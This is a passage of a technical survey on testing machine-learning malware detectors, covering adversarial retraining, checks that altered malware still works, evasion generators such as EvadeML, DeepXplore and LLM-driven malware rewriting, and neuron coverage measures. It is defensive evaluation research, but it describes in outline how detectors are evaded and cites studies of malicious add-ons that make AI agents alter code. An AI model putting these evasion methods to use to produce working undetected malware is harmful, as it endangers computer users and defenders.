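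The team compared three ways of training a detector. One used only ordinary training. The other two added retraining on inputs that had fooled the detector, either real PDFs from EvadeML or altered feature lists. In each round of retraining, the attack looked for inputs that the current detector missed, and the team added them to the training data as malicious examples and retrained the detector on the enlarged set. The rounds stopped when the attack found nothing new or reached a set limit. The team gave EvadeML 40 malicious PDFs to alter during retraining and kept 100 others for the final test.

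To make the altered feature lists, the team searched for a list x that minimised

Q(x) = f(x) + λ‖x − x₀‖²,

where x₀ describes the original malicious file, f is the detector's score and λ sets the price of moving away from the original. A small λ allows large changes. Nothing in the formula requires x to describe a PDF that opens, let alone one that does harm.

The table gives each detector's robustness against EvadeML.

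| Detector | Type | Ordinary training | Retrained on real PDFs | Retrained on feature lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | Structure | 16% | 96% | 62% |
| Hidost | Structure | 2% | 98% | 70% |
| PDFRate, numerical | Content | 2% | 96% | 100% |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | Content | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The yes-or-no version of PDFRate already resisted EvadeML, so using real PDFs could not improve it. With only 100 test files, the difference between 96% and 100% could be chance, but the difference between 62% and 96% is too large to be chance. Feature lists worked well in place of real files for the numerical version of PDFRate, but poorly for the structure-based detectors.

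Retraining on feature lists also made Hidost and numerical PDFRate catch noticeably less malware among unaltered PDFs when the permitted false-positive rate was around 1% or lower. Security products have to work in that range because attacks are rare. Retraining on real PDFs caused no comparable loss.

The feature-space search could make changes that no attacker would want, such as removing the script that does the damage. Tong and colleagues therefore looked for conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without destroying the harmful function. They deleted the objects in a malicious PDF one at a time and ran each result in a sandbox. If the malicious behaviour disappeared, they replaced the deleted object with a harmless one and ran the file again. A feature counted as conserved for that file if both changes stopped the malicious behaviour. Combining the results from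 many files left 8 conserved features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for yes-or-no PDFRate. The definition covers only yes-or-no features, so numerical PDFRate had none.

The team then repeated the feature-space retraining but did not let the search change the conserved features. Robustness rose from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. Yes-or-no PDFRate stayed at 100% and caught more unaltered malware at low false-positive rates than after plain feature-space retraining.

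A developer could not have found these features from the training statistics alone. Of the eight features that a standard statistical method picked for SL2013, only three were conserved. A missing author name, for example, may be a good sign of malware just because attackers are lazy, and an attacker can easily add one. An expert's obvious choice, protecting only the features that involve JavaScript, raised SL2013 to 100% but left Hidost at 53%.

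### When feature-space tests are good enough

The PDF results show that feature-space tests have some use, and the team's further attacks give another reason to keep them. Detectors retrained on EvadeML's files often failed against other attacks. Against MalGAN, which adds features typical of benign files, their robustness was 0% in most cases, while detectors retrained on feature lists with conserved features stayed at 100%. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the team never built the MalGAN variants as PDFs and only assumed it was possible, since the method only adds material.

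However, a custom attack on actual PDFs gave a similar result. It exploited a bug in PDFRate's feature extraction and reduced the robustness of the numerical version retrained on EvadeML's files to 30%, while the version retrained on feature lists stayed at 100%. Files from any one tool probably share patterns specific to that tool, which a detector can learn instead of the wider weakness.

Altered feature lists are also much faster to produce than altered programs. In the Windows malware experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues, PGD, a standard gradient method, took 0.002 seconds to produce one altered list. AIMED, which alters real programs and checks them in a sandbox, took 45.3 seconds per file. At these rates, a tester could make about 1.8 million lists or 79 files in an hour.

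Retraining on those lists barely hardened the malware detector. It correctly classified 76.25% of AIMED's files before retraining, 76.83% after retraining on PGD's lists and 95.24% after retraining on files from AIMED. Using 6,000 lists instead of 1,500 made no difference. Retraining on lists from another method, which all obeyed the team's written rules for Windows programs, gave 75.75%. A list must obey such rules to match a real file, but that doesn't guarantee that it resembles the files an attacker would produce.

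Retraining on PGD's lists did work on botnet traffic, where it raised robustness to 100% on all three datasets, including one that started at 0%. Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the contrast by comparing the directions in which the methods moved the features. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, PGD and the realistic method scored between 0.88 and 0.97 on botnet traffic, but only 0.39 on malware. Distance also mattered. AIMED's changes averaged about 42 times the distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified benign file, while PGD's averaged 0.02 times that distance.

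In the botnet experiment, however, even the "realistic" examples were feature lists, produced by a method that enforces the rules of network traffic. Dyrmishi and colleagues accepted these lists as realistic because a tester can in principle turn them back into traffic, but they knew of no attack that altered botnet traffic directly. The experiment's success therefore shows that unrestricted lists can stand in for lists that follow those rules, but not that they can stand in for live traffic.

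*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that retraining a model on small changes spread across all its inputs did not reliably protect it against changes to real programs. Retraining on changed programs gave no protection against the small, widespread changes.

All three studies measured how useful the inputs were for training, which is only indirect evidence of their value for testing, because an input can expose a real weakness even if training on it barely improves the model. A sensible compromise is to search feature lists first, build real files from the most promising ones, and record how often the detector misclassifies a file after misclassifying its feature list. If that rate is high for a particular detector, testing feature lists is a good proxy for testing real files.

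Participants at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019) discussed whether testers should first try to write down all the constraints. Sven Krasser of the security company CrowdStrike said that this can be extremely difficult for some file types. Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, who co-wrote the PDF study, answered that even a wrong model may work well for a specific purpose, and suggested concentrating on how well the alternatives perform. The study's results support his view, since protecting a handful of features was enough to repair most of the damage.

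### Checking that a changed file still does harm

No general method can decide whether any two programs behave identically. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define preserved semantics relative to a set of tests, so a changed file counts as equivalent if it gives the same results as the original on every test. The number of valid inputs depends heavily on how strict those tests are.

Checking that an altered app installs is a very weak test of whether it still works. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 Android apps that an earlier tool, ADE, had altered. All 100 installed. Of the 50 it then ran, 20 passed a check of the error logs, and only 8 of those also made the calls to Android observed in the originals.

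Pierazzi and colleagues' method should preserve behaviour by design, because the code it adds never runs. They installed and started their altered apps on an emulator, which they acknowledged was only a basic check. When Scano and colleagues tried the published version, it built only 4 of 100 apps for one detector and none for another, and none of the four ran properly. After two repairs, all 50 apps they ran passed the log check. The results table shows 32 of them passing the comparison of calls, although the paper's text gives 38.

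Scano and colleagues had an interest in a strict test, since their own tool passed it on 46 of 50 apps. Two of the four failures came from the software that unpacks and repacks apps, which broke the same two apps even when the team changed nothing. Any tester can run the same control by unpacking and repacking a file without editing it. If the file stops working, the intended edit is not the cause.

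A strict comparison can also reject good test inputs, because malware does not always behave the same way twice. In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) ran original and altered Windows malware several times each and found that 89% of the altered programs kept their behaviour. Some of the rest may have differed only by chance. *ConCap* (2025), which presents a system for generating and labelling malicious network traffic, reports that repeated runs of the same experiment are not fully identical either. Comparing several runs of the original input shows how much variation to expect without any alteration.

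A file that still runs may no longer be malicious. For example, an altered PDF might open normally and start its script, but the edit might have damaged the web address from which the script downloads malware. The program may still make all the expected calls, so a check that compares only which calls occur would accept the file as still malicious. But no malware is downloaded, so a benign verdict is not clear evidence of an error.

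Looking for the harm itself is safer. *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (2026) studies add-ons for AI agents that cause the agent to modify code maliciously. It counts an attack as successful only if a specific effect occurs in a sandbox, such as a marked file disappearing or a request reaching a listening server. This rule prevents many false claims of success, but it would also exclude malware that is waiting for a date or a command.

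Malware may also stay inactive because it detects the sandbox. According to *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026), malware increasingly checks what software a machine runs, and traces of AI software can distinguish sandboxes from real computers when older signs do not. Scano and colleagues used a physical phone partly for this reason. If an altered file does nothing in a sandbox, the tester should first check that the original did harm there.

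These checks can change a headline result considerably. In one experiment by Scano and colleagues, an earlier tool got 84% of its apps past a detector, but on average only 56% of the apps they ran kept their behaviour. Multiplying the two rates gives about 47% genuine false negatives, assuming that broken and working apps get past the detector equally often. If breaking malware also makes it look benign, the true figure is lower. Testers can avoid the assumption by checking every apparent false negative, but at the four minutes Scano and colleagues allowed for each pair of apps, checking 10,000 candidates on one phone would take about four weeks.

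## Generating inputs that a detector is likely to misclassify

Developers test a detector partly to learn how it will label inputs that nobody has seen before. An input can be new in several ways, and a tool that generates one kind of new input may be unable to generate another.

The easiest input to generate is a file that no antivirus company has scanned. Changing one unused byte in a program produces such a file, and a signature that matches only the exact original will miss it. A learned detector often gives the original and the changed file the same score, because both can have the same feature list.

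A new combination of known features is a harder test. For example, malicious PDFs seldom contain fonts, because attackers rarely bother to include text. A malicious PDF full of text contains only familiar features, but the model may not have been trained on that combination. Training data always omits many combinations. Just 30 yes-or-no features can be combined in more than a billion ways, so five million training files could cover at most 0.5% of them.

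Most generators cannot produce a new kind of attack, such as one that exploits an undiscovered flaw in a PDF reader or does harm in a way that none of the features describe. They start from a seed input, which is an existing file or feature list, and try to keep its harmful behaviour unchanged.

DeepXplore, EvadeML and a method based on model explanations all search mainly for new combinations. They differ in how they decide what to change.

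### DeepXplore

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) combines differential testing with gradient ascent. It requires at least two neural networks that do the same job, access to the internals of each, and seed inputs on which the networks agree. The seeds need no labels, because the tool treats any disagreement on a modified seed as a sign of error.

For each seed, the tool works as follows:

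1. It checks that all the networks put the seed in the same class, say malicious, and picks one network at random.
2. It picks at random a neuron that no test has activated yet. Neurons are the small calculating units that make up a network, and one counts as active when its output exceeds a set threshold.
3. It calculates how changing each feature would affect the scores and the neuron. The chosen network's score for "malicious" should fall, the other networks' scores should stay high, and the neuron's output should rise.
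4. It cancels or adjusts any change that the tester has forbidden, then moves the features one small step.
5. If the chosen network now disagrees with the others, the tool saves the new feature list and goes on to the next seed. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

The tool keeps cycling through the seeds until its tests have activated the share of neurons that the tester asked for. Each step tries to increase

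Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x),

where the sum covers every network k except the chosen network j. Here x is the feature list, c is the class that all the networks gave the seed, Fₖ(x)[c] is network k's score for that class, and fₙ(x) is the output of the chosen neuron. A larger λ₁ puts more weight on lowering the chosen network's score, and a larger λ₂ puts more weight on activating new neurons.

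Suppose networks A, B and C give a PDF malicious scores of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90, and the tool picks C. The PDF experiments used λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 0.1. With those values and a neuron output of 0, the sum is 0.95 + 0.93 − 1.80 = 0.08. Some steps later, the scores are 0.91, 0.88 and 0.45 and the neuron's output is 0.30, so the sum has risen to 0.91 + 0.88 − 0.90 + 0.03 = 0.92. If the threshold is 0.50, C now labels the file benign while A and B still label it malicious.

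Lowering all three scores by the same amount would have left the sum at 0.08. The sum improves only when C's score separates from the other two, so the search is not directed toward files that all three networks miss, which are the most dangerous ones.

The neuron term is meant to stop the search from finding the same weakness repeatedly. Pei and colleagues tested the tool with and without it on networks that read handwritten digits. In three trials, including the term reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%, but the new images were 7% to 30% further from their seeds. The team took the greater distance as a gain in diversity, but it is a weak measure of diversity because images can all be far from their seeds and still expose the same fault.

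### DeepXplore on apps and PDFs

Six of the 15 networks in the study were malware detectors. Three used Drebin, a collection of 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious Android apps, each described by 545,333 yes-or-no features. The team trained these networks on 66% of the apps and measured accuracies of 98.6%, 96.8% and 92.7% on the rest.

Pei and colleagues knew of no public neural network for detecting malicious PDFs, so they built three, using the 135 features of PDFRate. They trained the networks on 5,000 benign and 12,205 malicious files and tested them on 5,000 of each from other sources. Each labelled about 96% of the test files correctly.

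In the Android tests, the tool could only add entries to the manifest, the part of an app that declares its permissions and components. It could not change features of the code or remove a permission that the app might need. For PDFs, it followed limits that earlier research had set for each feature.

The team ran the tool with 2,000 random seeds for each network. It found 2,000 disagreements for every Android network, and 1,103, 789 and 1,253 for the three PDF networks.

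These totals combine false positives and false negatives, so they do not show how much malware the detectors would miss. Pei and colleagues say that the classes in their test sets were of similar size, but a random third of Drebin would be about 96% benign. If the seeds had that mix, most of the Android disagreements involved benign apps. On such a test set, a rule that labels every app benign would be more accurate than the weakest of the three networks, so it is unsurprising that inputs that made the networks disagree were easy to find.

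The team also reports only altered feature lists, not rebuilt apps or PDFs. This matters more for PDFs than for Android apps, because a tester can usually add a manifest entry to a real app, whereas PDF features depend on one another. In one published example, the file's size, number of objects and number of actions all changed, and a real PDF would have to match all the new values at once. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes the same drawback in other gradient-based attacks on PDF detectors, which find their inputs in feature space and so produce no actual malware.

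The tool is fast, however. On a laptop with a graphics processor, it found a first disagreement between the PDF networks in 0.05 to 0.25 seconds, and between the Android networks in about 6 to 8 seconds. It needed up to 31 seconds and 6 seeds to activate every neuron at least once in the PDF networks, and up to 196 seconds and 16 seeds in the Android ones.

Pei and colleagues measured the effect of retraining for the digit networks only. They added 100 generated images to the training data and labelled each one by a majority vote of the networks. Average accuracy rose by 1 to 3 percentage points more than when they added the same number of random images or ordinary adversarial ones. Malware detectors might not gain as much, and majority voting is riskier for them because several detectors can easily share a mistake.

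Another experiment with digits could be more useful to security teams. The team labelled 30% of the nines in a training set as ones, trained a network on it and compared that network with one trained on clean data. They then searched for training images similar to the inputs on which the two networks disagreed, and found 95.6% of the mislabelled images. A similar search might find incorrect antivirus labels if the developers have a cleaner dataset for comparison.

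The method works poorly on networks that are nearly the same. When the training sets of two digit networks differed by one image out of 60,000, the search stopped after 1,000 steps without finding an input that the networks classified differently. When the sets differed by 10,000 images, it found one in 257 steps on average. A developer who compares this month's detector with last month's may therefore find few disagreements, even if both have serious faults.

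Like any differential test, DeepXplore misses an error if all the networks it compares make it. Pei and colleagues consider such errors unlikely in practice because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. This view is too optimistic for malware detectors. Even the three Android networks in their study shared a dataset and a feature format.

### EvadeML

Many malware detectors have no slope that gradient ascent can use. The original PDFRate, for example, is a random forest whose score is the share of its decision trees that vote "malicious". A tiny change to a feature usually leaves every vote the same, so the score doesn't indicate which direction to search.

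*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) describes EvadeML, the tool that Tong and colleagues later used for retraining. EvadeML needs only the detector's score for each file and a rough idea of what kind of features the detector uses. It uses genetic programming, a trial-and-error search modelled on evolution. It starts with a malicious PDF that the detector catches and makes 48 altered copies by deleting objects, inserting objects from harmless PDFs or replacing one object with another.

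Every copy then gets a fitness score. For PDFRate, whose usual threshold is 0.5, the rule is

fitness = 0.5 − PDFRate's score, if the copy still behaves maliciously.

A copy that no longer behaves maliciously gets the lowest possible fitness, so positive fitness means that the tool has found a false negative. If two working copies score 0.70 and 0.62, their fitness is −0.20 and −0.12, and the search favours the second. A third copy might score 0.10 because an edit broke its script. Without the behaviour check, the search would rank that copy highest and fill the next generation with harmless files.

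The tool alters the fittest copies again, for up to 20 generations. It replaces broken copies with the original file, the best copy so far or the best one from the previous generation, so that some of the population always keeps the harmful behaviour. It also stores sequences of edits that worked and tries them on later seeds.

To check behaviour, Xu and colleagues opened each copy in a sandbox with an old version of Acrobat Reader and recorded which web addresses and servers it tried to contact. They had run each seed ten times to see which records were most consistent. They also tried a tool that looks for malicious code without checking that the code runs in a real PDF reader, but it accepted many files that would not have worked.

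The team chose its seeds from 10,980 malicious PDFs in a public archive. Only 1,414 showed the expected network activity in the sandbox, and 1,384 unique files still worked after the team's software had unpacked and repacked them. PDFRate detected 1,378 of these. The other detector, which Xu and colleagues call Hidost (Tong and colleagues call this version SL2013), detected only 502. Hidost missed the other 882 working malicious files before the search began, although it is unclear whether the repacking contributed. The team used the 500 files that both detectors caught as seeds.

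For each of the 500 seeds, EvadeML found a working malicious variant that PDFRate labelled benign, and it did the same for Hidost. On one desktop computer, the search averaged 16 minutes per seed for PDFRate and 5 minutes for Hidost. The sandbox took up most of that time, with 16 virtual machines that could check about 1,000 files an hour. Some seeds needed several attempts, and the tool reached 100% on PDFRate only in the fourth round, after it had collected useful edits from other seeds.

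Hidost's developers had tested it against what they considered the strongest conceivable attack, and the number of missed files rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. Designers of such attacks typically assumed that an attacker could add content to a PDF but not remove any. EvadeML could also remove content, but 761 of its 2,859 successful variants against Hidost contained only additions, so it found errors that the hand-designed test had missed even under the older assumption.

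The successful variants also helped explain the errors. In one case, PDFRate's score fell from 0.998 to 0.43 after the tool inserted some ordinary pages, and the feature that mattered most was the number of fonts. PDFRate had learned that malicious files lack fonts, which was true of its training data, but an attacker can include fonts in a malicious file.

Xu and colleagues then tested each detector on the variants that had got past the other. For 388 of the 500 seeds, the variants that Hidost missed also got past PDFRate. The variants that PDFRate missed got past Hidost for only two seeds. A tester who used PDFRate to check Hidost by differential testing would therefore have seen no disagreement on many of the variants that Hidost missed.

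EvadeML requires the detector's score, but some products return only a verdict. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) uses edit counts instead of a score. Its method keeps altering a file and records how many edits it takes to change the detector's verdict and how many to stop the malicious behaviour. A variant is promising if its verdict changes before its behaviour does. This method also succeeded every time on the same 500 seeds and two detectors.

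These successes are strong evidence against the two detectors because the files are real and running them in the sandbox confirmed what they do. A failed search would be much weaker evidence in a detector's favor because, as Xu and colleagues point out, more computing time or human ingenuity might still find a variant that evades it.

### Explanation-guided testing

EvadeML learns which edits are useful by trying them. Sun, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Mate! Are You Really Aware?*, instead chose the edits in advance by analysing one model they could examine in full. They used SHAP, a standard method for explaining predictions, which divides a model's score among the features of the input. A feature with a positive SHAP value pushed the score towards malicious, and one with a negative value pushed it towards benign. The same feature can have different values in different files.

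From these values the team calculated the Accrued Malicious Magnitude, or AMM, of each feature:

AMM = (highest SHAP value − lowest SHAP value) × number of files with a SHAP value above the feature's mean.

The subtraction measures how far a change in the feature could move the score, and the count measures how many files the change might help. Suppose one feature's SHAP values range from −0.4 to 0.6, and 300 files are above its mean. Its AMM is 1.0 × 300 = 300. A second feature has twice the range but only 50 files above its mean, so its AMM is 2.0 × 50 = 100. The second feature can have a larger effect on a single file, but the method selects the first because it is useful on more files.

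The method then chooses the value of that feature that pushes most strongly towards benign, adds the feature-value pair to a list if a tester can make the change in a real file, and repeats the process on a reduced set of files. The paper describes this reduction inconsistently. In the text, the method removes the files that already have the chosen value, but in the printed algorithm it removes the files that do not.

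In the Android tests, the finished list had 75 entries. Software added the corresponding manifest entries and put the other additions in code that never runs. The design should preserve an app's behaviour, but Sun and colleagues do not report running the rebuilt apps to confirm this. Scano and colleagues found that many apps built by earlier tools on the same principle did not work properly.

The team chose the changes using a model built with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. They made 3,000 altered malicious apps and used them to test eight machine-learning detectors and 60 antivirus engines on VirusTotal. Four of the eight detectors used Drebin's features, and their detection rate fell by an average of 74 percentage points. One of these, a linear model, missed every altered app. The other four used features from MaMaDroid, which summarises how an app's functions call one another.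 Their average detection rate fell by 52.5 points, to 36.5%.

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference between models to their high-AMM features. Altered apps worked best against models whose high-AMM features were similar to those of the model that had guided the changes. The method also worked on Windows programs, although only 17 features were suitable for editing. Three of the four Windows detectors caught an average of 35.6% of the altered files. The changes were less effective against the fourth, a neural network.

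The antivirus results need more caution because the paper's introduction gives a figure of 37.35 engines bypassed, which includes about 28 that had already missed the original app. On average, 32.0 of the 60 engines flagged an original app and 22.7 flagged its altered version, a drop of about nine.

Some of the loss may have nothing to do with AMM. Rebuilding an Android app invalidates its signature, and Meng and colleagues saw about a quarter of malicious verdicts disappear after re-signing alone. Sun and colleagues lost 29% and report no control in which they rebuilt the apps without adding anything. *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, offers a partial control by comparing AMM with a simpler rule that picks features much more common in one class than in the other. The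 average number of engines that flagged an app fell from 33.7 to 27.4 with the simpler rule and to 23.3 with AMM. Both sets of apps went through the same rebuilding, so only the difference of about four engines clearly comes from AMM's better choice of features.

Sun and colleagues also tried to repair a detector by retraining it without its fragile features, those with high AMM values that contributed little to its overall accuracy. The retrained detector caught 87.8% of unaltered malware, about seven percentage points less than before. On one set of altered apps, the detection rate rose from under 15% to about 78%. However, the team made those apps by changing the features that contributed most to accuracy. They did not run a new AMM search against the repaired detector, which a tester should do because an attacker would.

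### How the three methods compare

| | DeepXplore | EvadeML | AMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Internals of at least two neural networks | Scores from the detector under test | Full access to one model, verdicts from the others |
| What it produces | Feature lists | Working PDFs | Rebuilt apps and Windows programs |
| Check on validity | Rules about which features may change | Sandbox run for each variant | Additions designed not to affect behaviour |
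| Errors it can find | False positives and false negatives | False negatives | False negatives |
| Reported time | Under 1 second (PDF) or 6 to 8 seconds (Android) for a first disagreement | 5 or 16 minutes per seed | 6 hours to compute explanations, then 30 seconds to select features |

He et al. criticise many published attacks as impractical because they assume detailed knowledge of the target. A company testing its own detector has that knowledge, so it can use any of the three methods that works with its type of model. Outside evaluators may see only the detector's verdicts, which leaves them fewer options. They could run an AMM search on their own model and try the resulting files on the product.

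EvadeML gives the best evidence that a particular verdict is wrong, because it checks each successful file in a sandbox. Checks in Android studies are often weaker. In their review of earlier work, Scano and colleagues note that some researchers only confirmed that an altered app could be repackaged, while most also checked that it installed without errors. Researchers who ran the apps typically checked that the apps launched without crashing, which an app can still do after losing its harmful behaviour.

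None of the methods gives a reliable count of distinct errors. EvadeML found 16,985 variants that PDFRate missed, but they came from 72 sequences of edits and involved only 68 features. Fifteen of the shorter sequences were enough to produce variants that evaded PDFRate for 400 of the 500 seeds. The AMM method has even less variety because it applies the same list of changes to every app. In one example, one app needed 75 changes to get past the detector and another needed 290. DeepXplore may well find more varied errors, because it chooses new changes for each seed and uses the neuron term to spread its search, but the three studies have no common measure for comparing the variety of errors they found.

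The range of edits is narrow too. He and colleagues observe that current query-based attacks on malware detectors, which learn from the detector's repeated responses, only insert harmless-looking features and leave the malicious ones untouched. This is a safe way to keep the malware working, but a detector could pass many tests that never include a file whose harmful part looks different. EvadeML is a partial exception among the three because it makes deletions.

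The times in the table come from different computers and measure different work. If the six hours of explanations served 3,000 altered apps, they would add about seven seconds per app, which is close to DeepXplore's time for an Android feature list. At 16 minutes per seed, EvadeML would need about 111 days to process 10,000 seeds on one computer. The sandbox runs are independent, so adding machines would easily shorten this. Xu and colleagues' search often broke files, and they suggest that a model that learned which edits preserve behaviour could avoid spending sandbox time on broken files.

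All three methods can also produce inputs that another part of the product flags as unusual. In a case study by He and colleagues, drift-detection software detected a high proportion of altered malware, probably because the alterations had made it less like the training data. When a file gets past the model, the tester therefore needs to run it through the complete system before deciding how serious the error is.

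### Newer generators and language models

The AMM method only adds material that never runs, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that watches a program run would easily pass their tests. Testing such a detector requires changing what the program does. Digregorio and colleagues used gradients to choose extra calls to the operating system, then changed real Windows programs to make those calls. Most of the altered programs kept their original behaviour. An earlier method had always preserved behaviour, but it put a wrapper around the program instead of editing its bytes. Digregorio and colleagues' approach is guided by gradients, like DeepXplore, and produces real files, like EvadeML, but it requires more complicated engineering and breaks some programs.

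Several recent projects use language models to choose or write the changes. In *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025), a manipulator model proposes a feature to add to a malicious app's Drebin feature set. If the detector still catches the app, an analyzer model explains the result and the manipulator tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The study measures how often this succeeds and how many attempts it takes. The method resembles explanation-guided testing, but uses a written explanation instead of the SHAP calculation. The manipulator changes the feature set, so a tester would still have to build each app and check it.

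*LLMalMorph* (2025) instead uses a language model to rewrite parts of the source code of ten malware samples, then measures how many VirusTotal engines detect each variant. It compares each variant's behaviour with the original's and uses a cut-off of 0.96 to decide whether function was preserved. It also records the hours people spent debugging the variants, which studies of automatic generation often leave out. The sample is very small, which the paper attributes to the scarcity of up-to-date malware source code.

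*MalGEN* (2025) is a testbed in which several software agents turn a description of malicious behaviour into separate pieces of code, then combine and package them as a program for an isolated environment. The team first evaluates whether the testbed can produce working programs, then examines how realistic, diverse and capable of harm they are and how antivirus products respond to them.

This design is more likely to produce a new kind of attack because it starts from a description instead of a seed file. It can combine known behaviours in an order that no existing malware uses. However, the tester still supplies the description, and a language model trained on published code will probably tend to use familiar techniques. A program that is new to the detector may therefore contain only techniques that an analyst already knows.

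*Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey, describes AdvTG, which generates altered malicious traffic meant to remain functional. This traffic evaded detection more than 40% of the time across six models and six datasets. The survey also describes Incalmo, which translates a language model's general instructions into commands on a network. With it, language models completed multistage attacks in 9 of 10 test environments. That rate measures completed attacks rather than evasion, so it is not comparable with AdvTG's. A tester could use Incalmo to produce whole attacks, including the traffic between stages, and AdvTG to test how a detector responds to changes in the traffic.

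Testing a detector on working variants as well as simpler inputs can reveal that it tolerates random noise but fails on real changes to programs. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) tests its detectors on unaltered files, on feature lists with random noise, and on programs that an automatic tool has rewritten without breaking them. The programs chosen for rewriting came from the test set, so a detector gets no credit for recognising a file it saw in training.

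It is less clear whether developers can improve a detector by retraining it on generated malware. *Phantomware* (2026), which presents a tool for generating variants of emerging malware, notes that few studies have examined this. The PDF experiments by Tong and colleagues give developers who retrain on one generator's output good reason to test the new model with a different generator.

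## Measuring how much of a model's behaviour the tests exercise

Neither the number of generated files nor code coverage shows how thoroughly tests exercise a learned detector, so researchers have proposed other coverage criteria. A coverage criterion is a rule for calculating the share of a program's or model's possible behaviour that a test suite exercises. The criteria differ mainly in what they count as a piece of behaviour, so the same tests can score 100% on one and 30% on another.

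### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced, is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. If N is the set of neurons, T the set of tests and t the threshold, then

neuron coverage = |{n in N : output of n exceeds t for at least one test in T}| / |N|.

(The formula printed in the paper requires the neuron to be active on every test, but the text and the results follow the rule given here.)

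Suppose a small network has four neurons and three test files produce these outputs:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| File B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| File C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, file A activates neurons 1 and 2, and file B activates neurons 2 and 3. Together they cover three of the network's four neurons, or 75%. File C activates only neuron 4, but that raises coverage to 100%.

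Pei and colleagues compared neuron coverage with code coverage using ten random files from each test set. The ten files executed all of the code, but activated only 17% to 20% of the neurons in the three PDF detectors and 10% to 29% in the three Android detectors. The full PDF test set of 10,000 files activated every neuron, yet each PDF detector labelled only about 96% of the files correctly, making more than 350 errors. Because every neuron had already been activated, further tests could not raise coverage, however different they were.

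Unlike a line of code, which may not run, every neuron produces an output for every input, so the tester has to decide how high an output counts as active. Pei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75 in this experiment. Where layers had different output ranges, they first rescaled each layer so that its lowest output became 0 and its highest became 1. This means the neuron with the highest output in a rescaled layer always counts as active, even if its original output was tiny.

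The argument for the measure is that different neurons tend to respond to different features. In a digit-reading network with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared 46. Varied tests should therefore activate more of the network. But a malware detector has only two classes, so a malware tester would need to know whether different malware families activate different neurons, and the experiment does not show this.

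Full neuron coverage means that every neuron has been active at least once, but it leaves most combinations untested. Four neurons have 16 possible on-off patterns, and the three files produce three of them. If the detector makes an error only when neurons 1 and 4 are both active, none of the three files will trigger it. The smallest of the PDF detectors has 402 neurons, so in theory it has 2⁴⁰² patterns.

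One compromise is to count the on-off combinations of each pair of neurons. The four neurons form six pairs with four combinations each, and the three files produce 17 of these 24 combinations, or 71%. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes a method called DeepCT that counts such combinations among the neurons of one layer. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes criteria for how changes in one layer affect the next, and notes that they require more tests than single-neuron measures. The number of pair combinations grows quickly with layer size, reaching 79,600 for a layer of 200 neurons, the size used in the PDF detectors. Covering them all could still leave some combinations of three neurons untested.

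### Dividing up each neuron's range

With a threshold of 0.5, a neuron counts as active whether its output is 0.51 or 0.99, although the two outputs may affect the verdict very differently. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed several finer measures. One is k-multisection coverage, for which the tester records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data and divides that range into k equal sections. Coverage is the fraction of sections, across all neurons, that the tests reach.

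If each neuron in the example ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 4, the sections are 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 1. Neuron 1 outputs 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, which fall into two sections. Neuron 2 also reaches two, and neurons 3 and 4 reach three each. The three files therefore cover 10 of the 16 sections, or 62.5%, although they gave full neuron coverage.

The files reach all eight sections with k = 2, but only 12 of 40, or 30%, with k = 10. Full coverage takes more tests as k grows, because each test reaches only one section per neuron and covering all k sections therefore takes at least k tests. On a digit network with 52 neurons, Ma and colleagues found that 10,000 test images covered 64.5% of the sections at k = 1,000 and 37.3% at k = 10,000. To reach 100% at k = 10,000, no two images could have fallen into the same section of any neuron. A low score may therefore mean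 only that the test suite is small for the chosen k.

*DeepGini* (2019) also points out that almost all tests get the same score individually, because a single test usually fills one section of each neuron. The measure can compare large test suites but cannot help an analyst decide which of a thousand new files to examine first.

Full k-multisection coverage means that the tests have reached all k sections of the output range each neuron showed on the training data. It doesn't measure which combinations of neuron outputs the tests have reached, and some sections may be impossible to reach. For example, a neuron that responds to only three yes-or-no features has at most eight different outputs, so tests can reach at most eight of 1,000 sections.

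Each neuron has two corner regions, one above its highest training output and one below its lowest. Boundary coverage is the share of these regions that the tests reach. The three files keep every neuron within its training range, so they cover none of the eight regions. A fourth file that raised neuron 3's output to 1.2 would cover one, or 12.5%. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions, so the same file would cover one of four, or 25%.

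Corner regions matter to a security tester because attackers may send files unlike anything in the training data. On ResNet-50, a large image classifier, 5,000 ordinary images covered 4.1% of the corner regions. When Ma and colleagues added 5,000 images altered by one attack method, coverage rose to 11.5%. They did not compare this with adding 5,000 more ordinary images, so some of the increase may come from doubling the number of tests.

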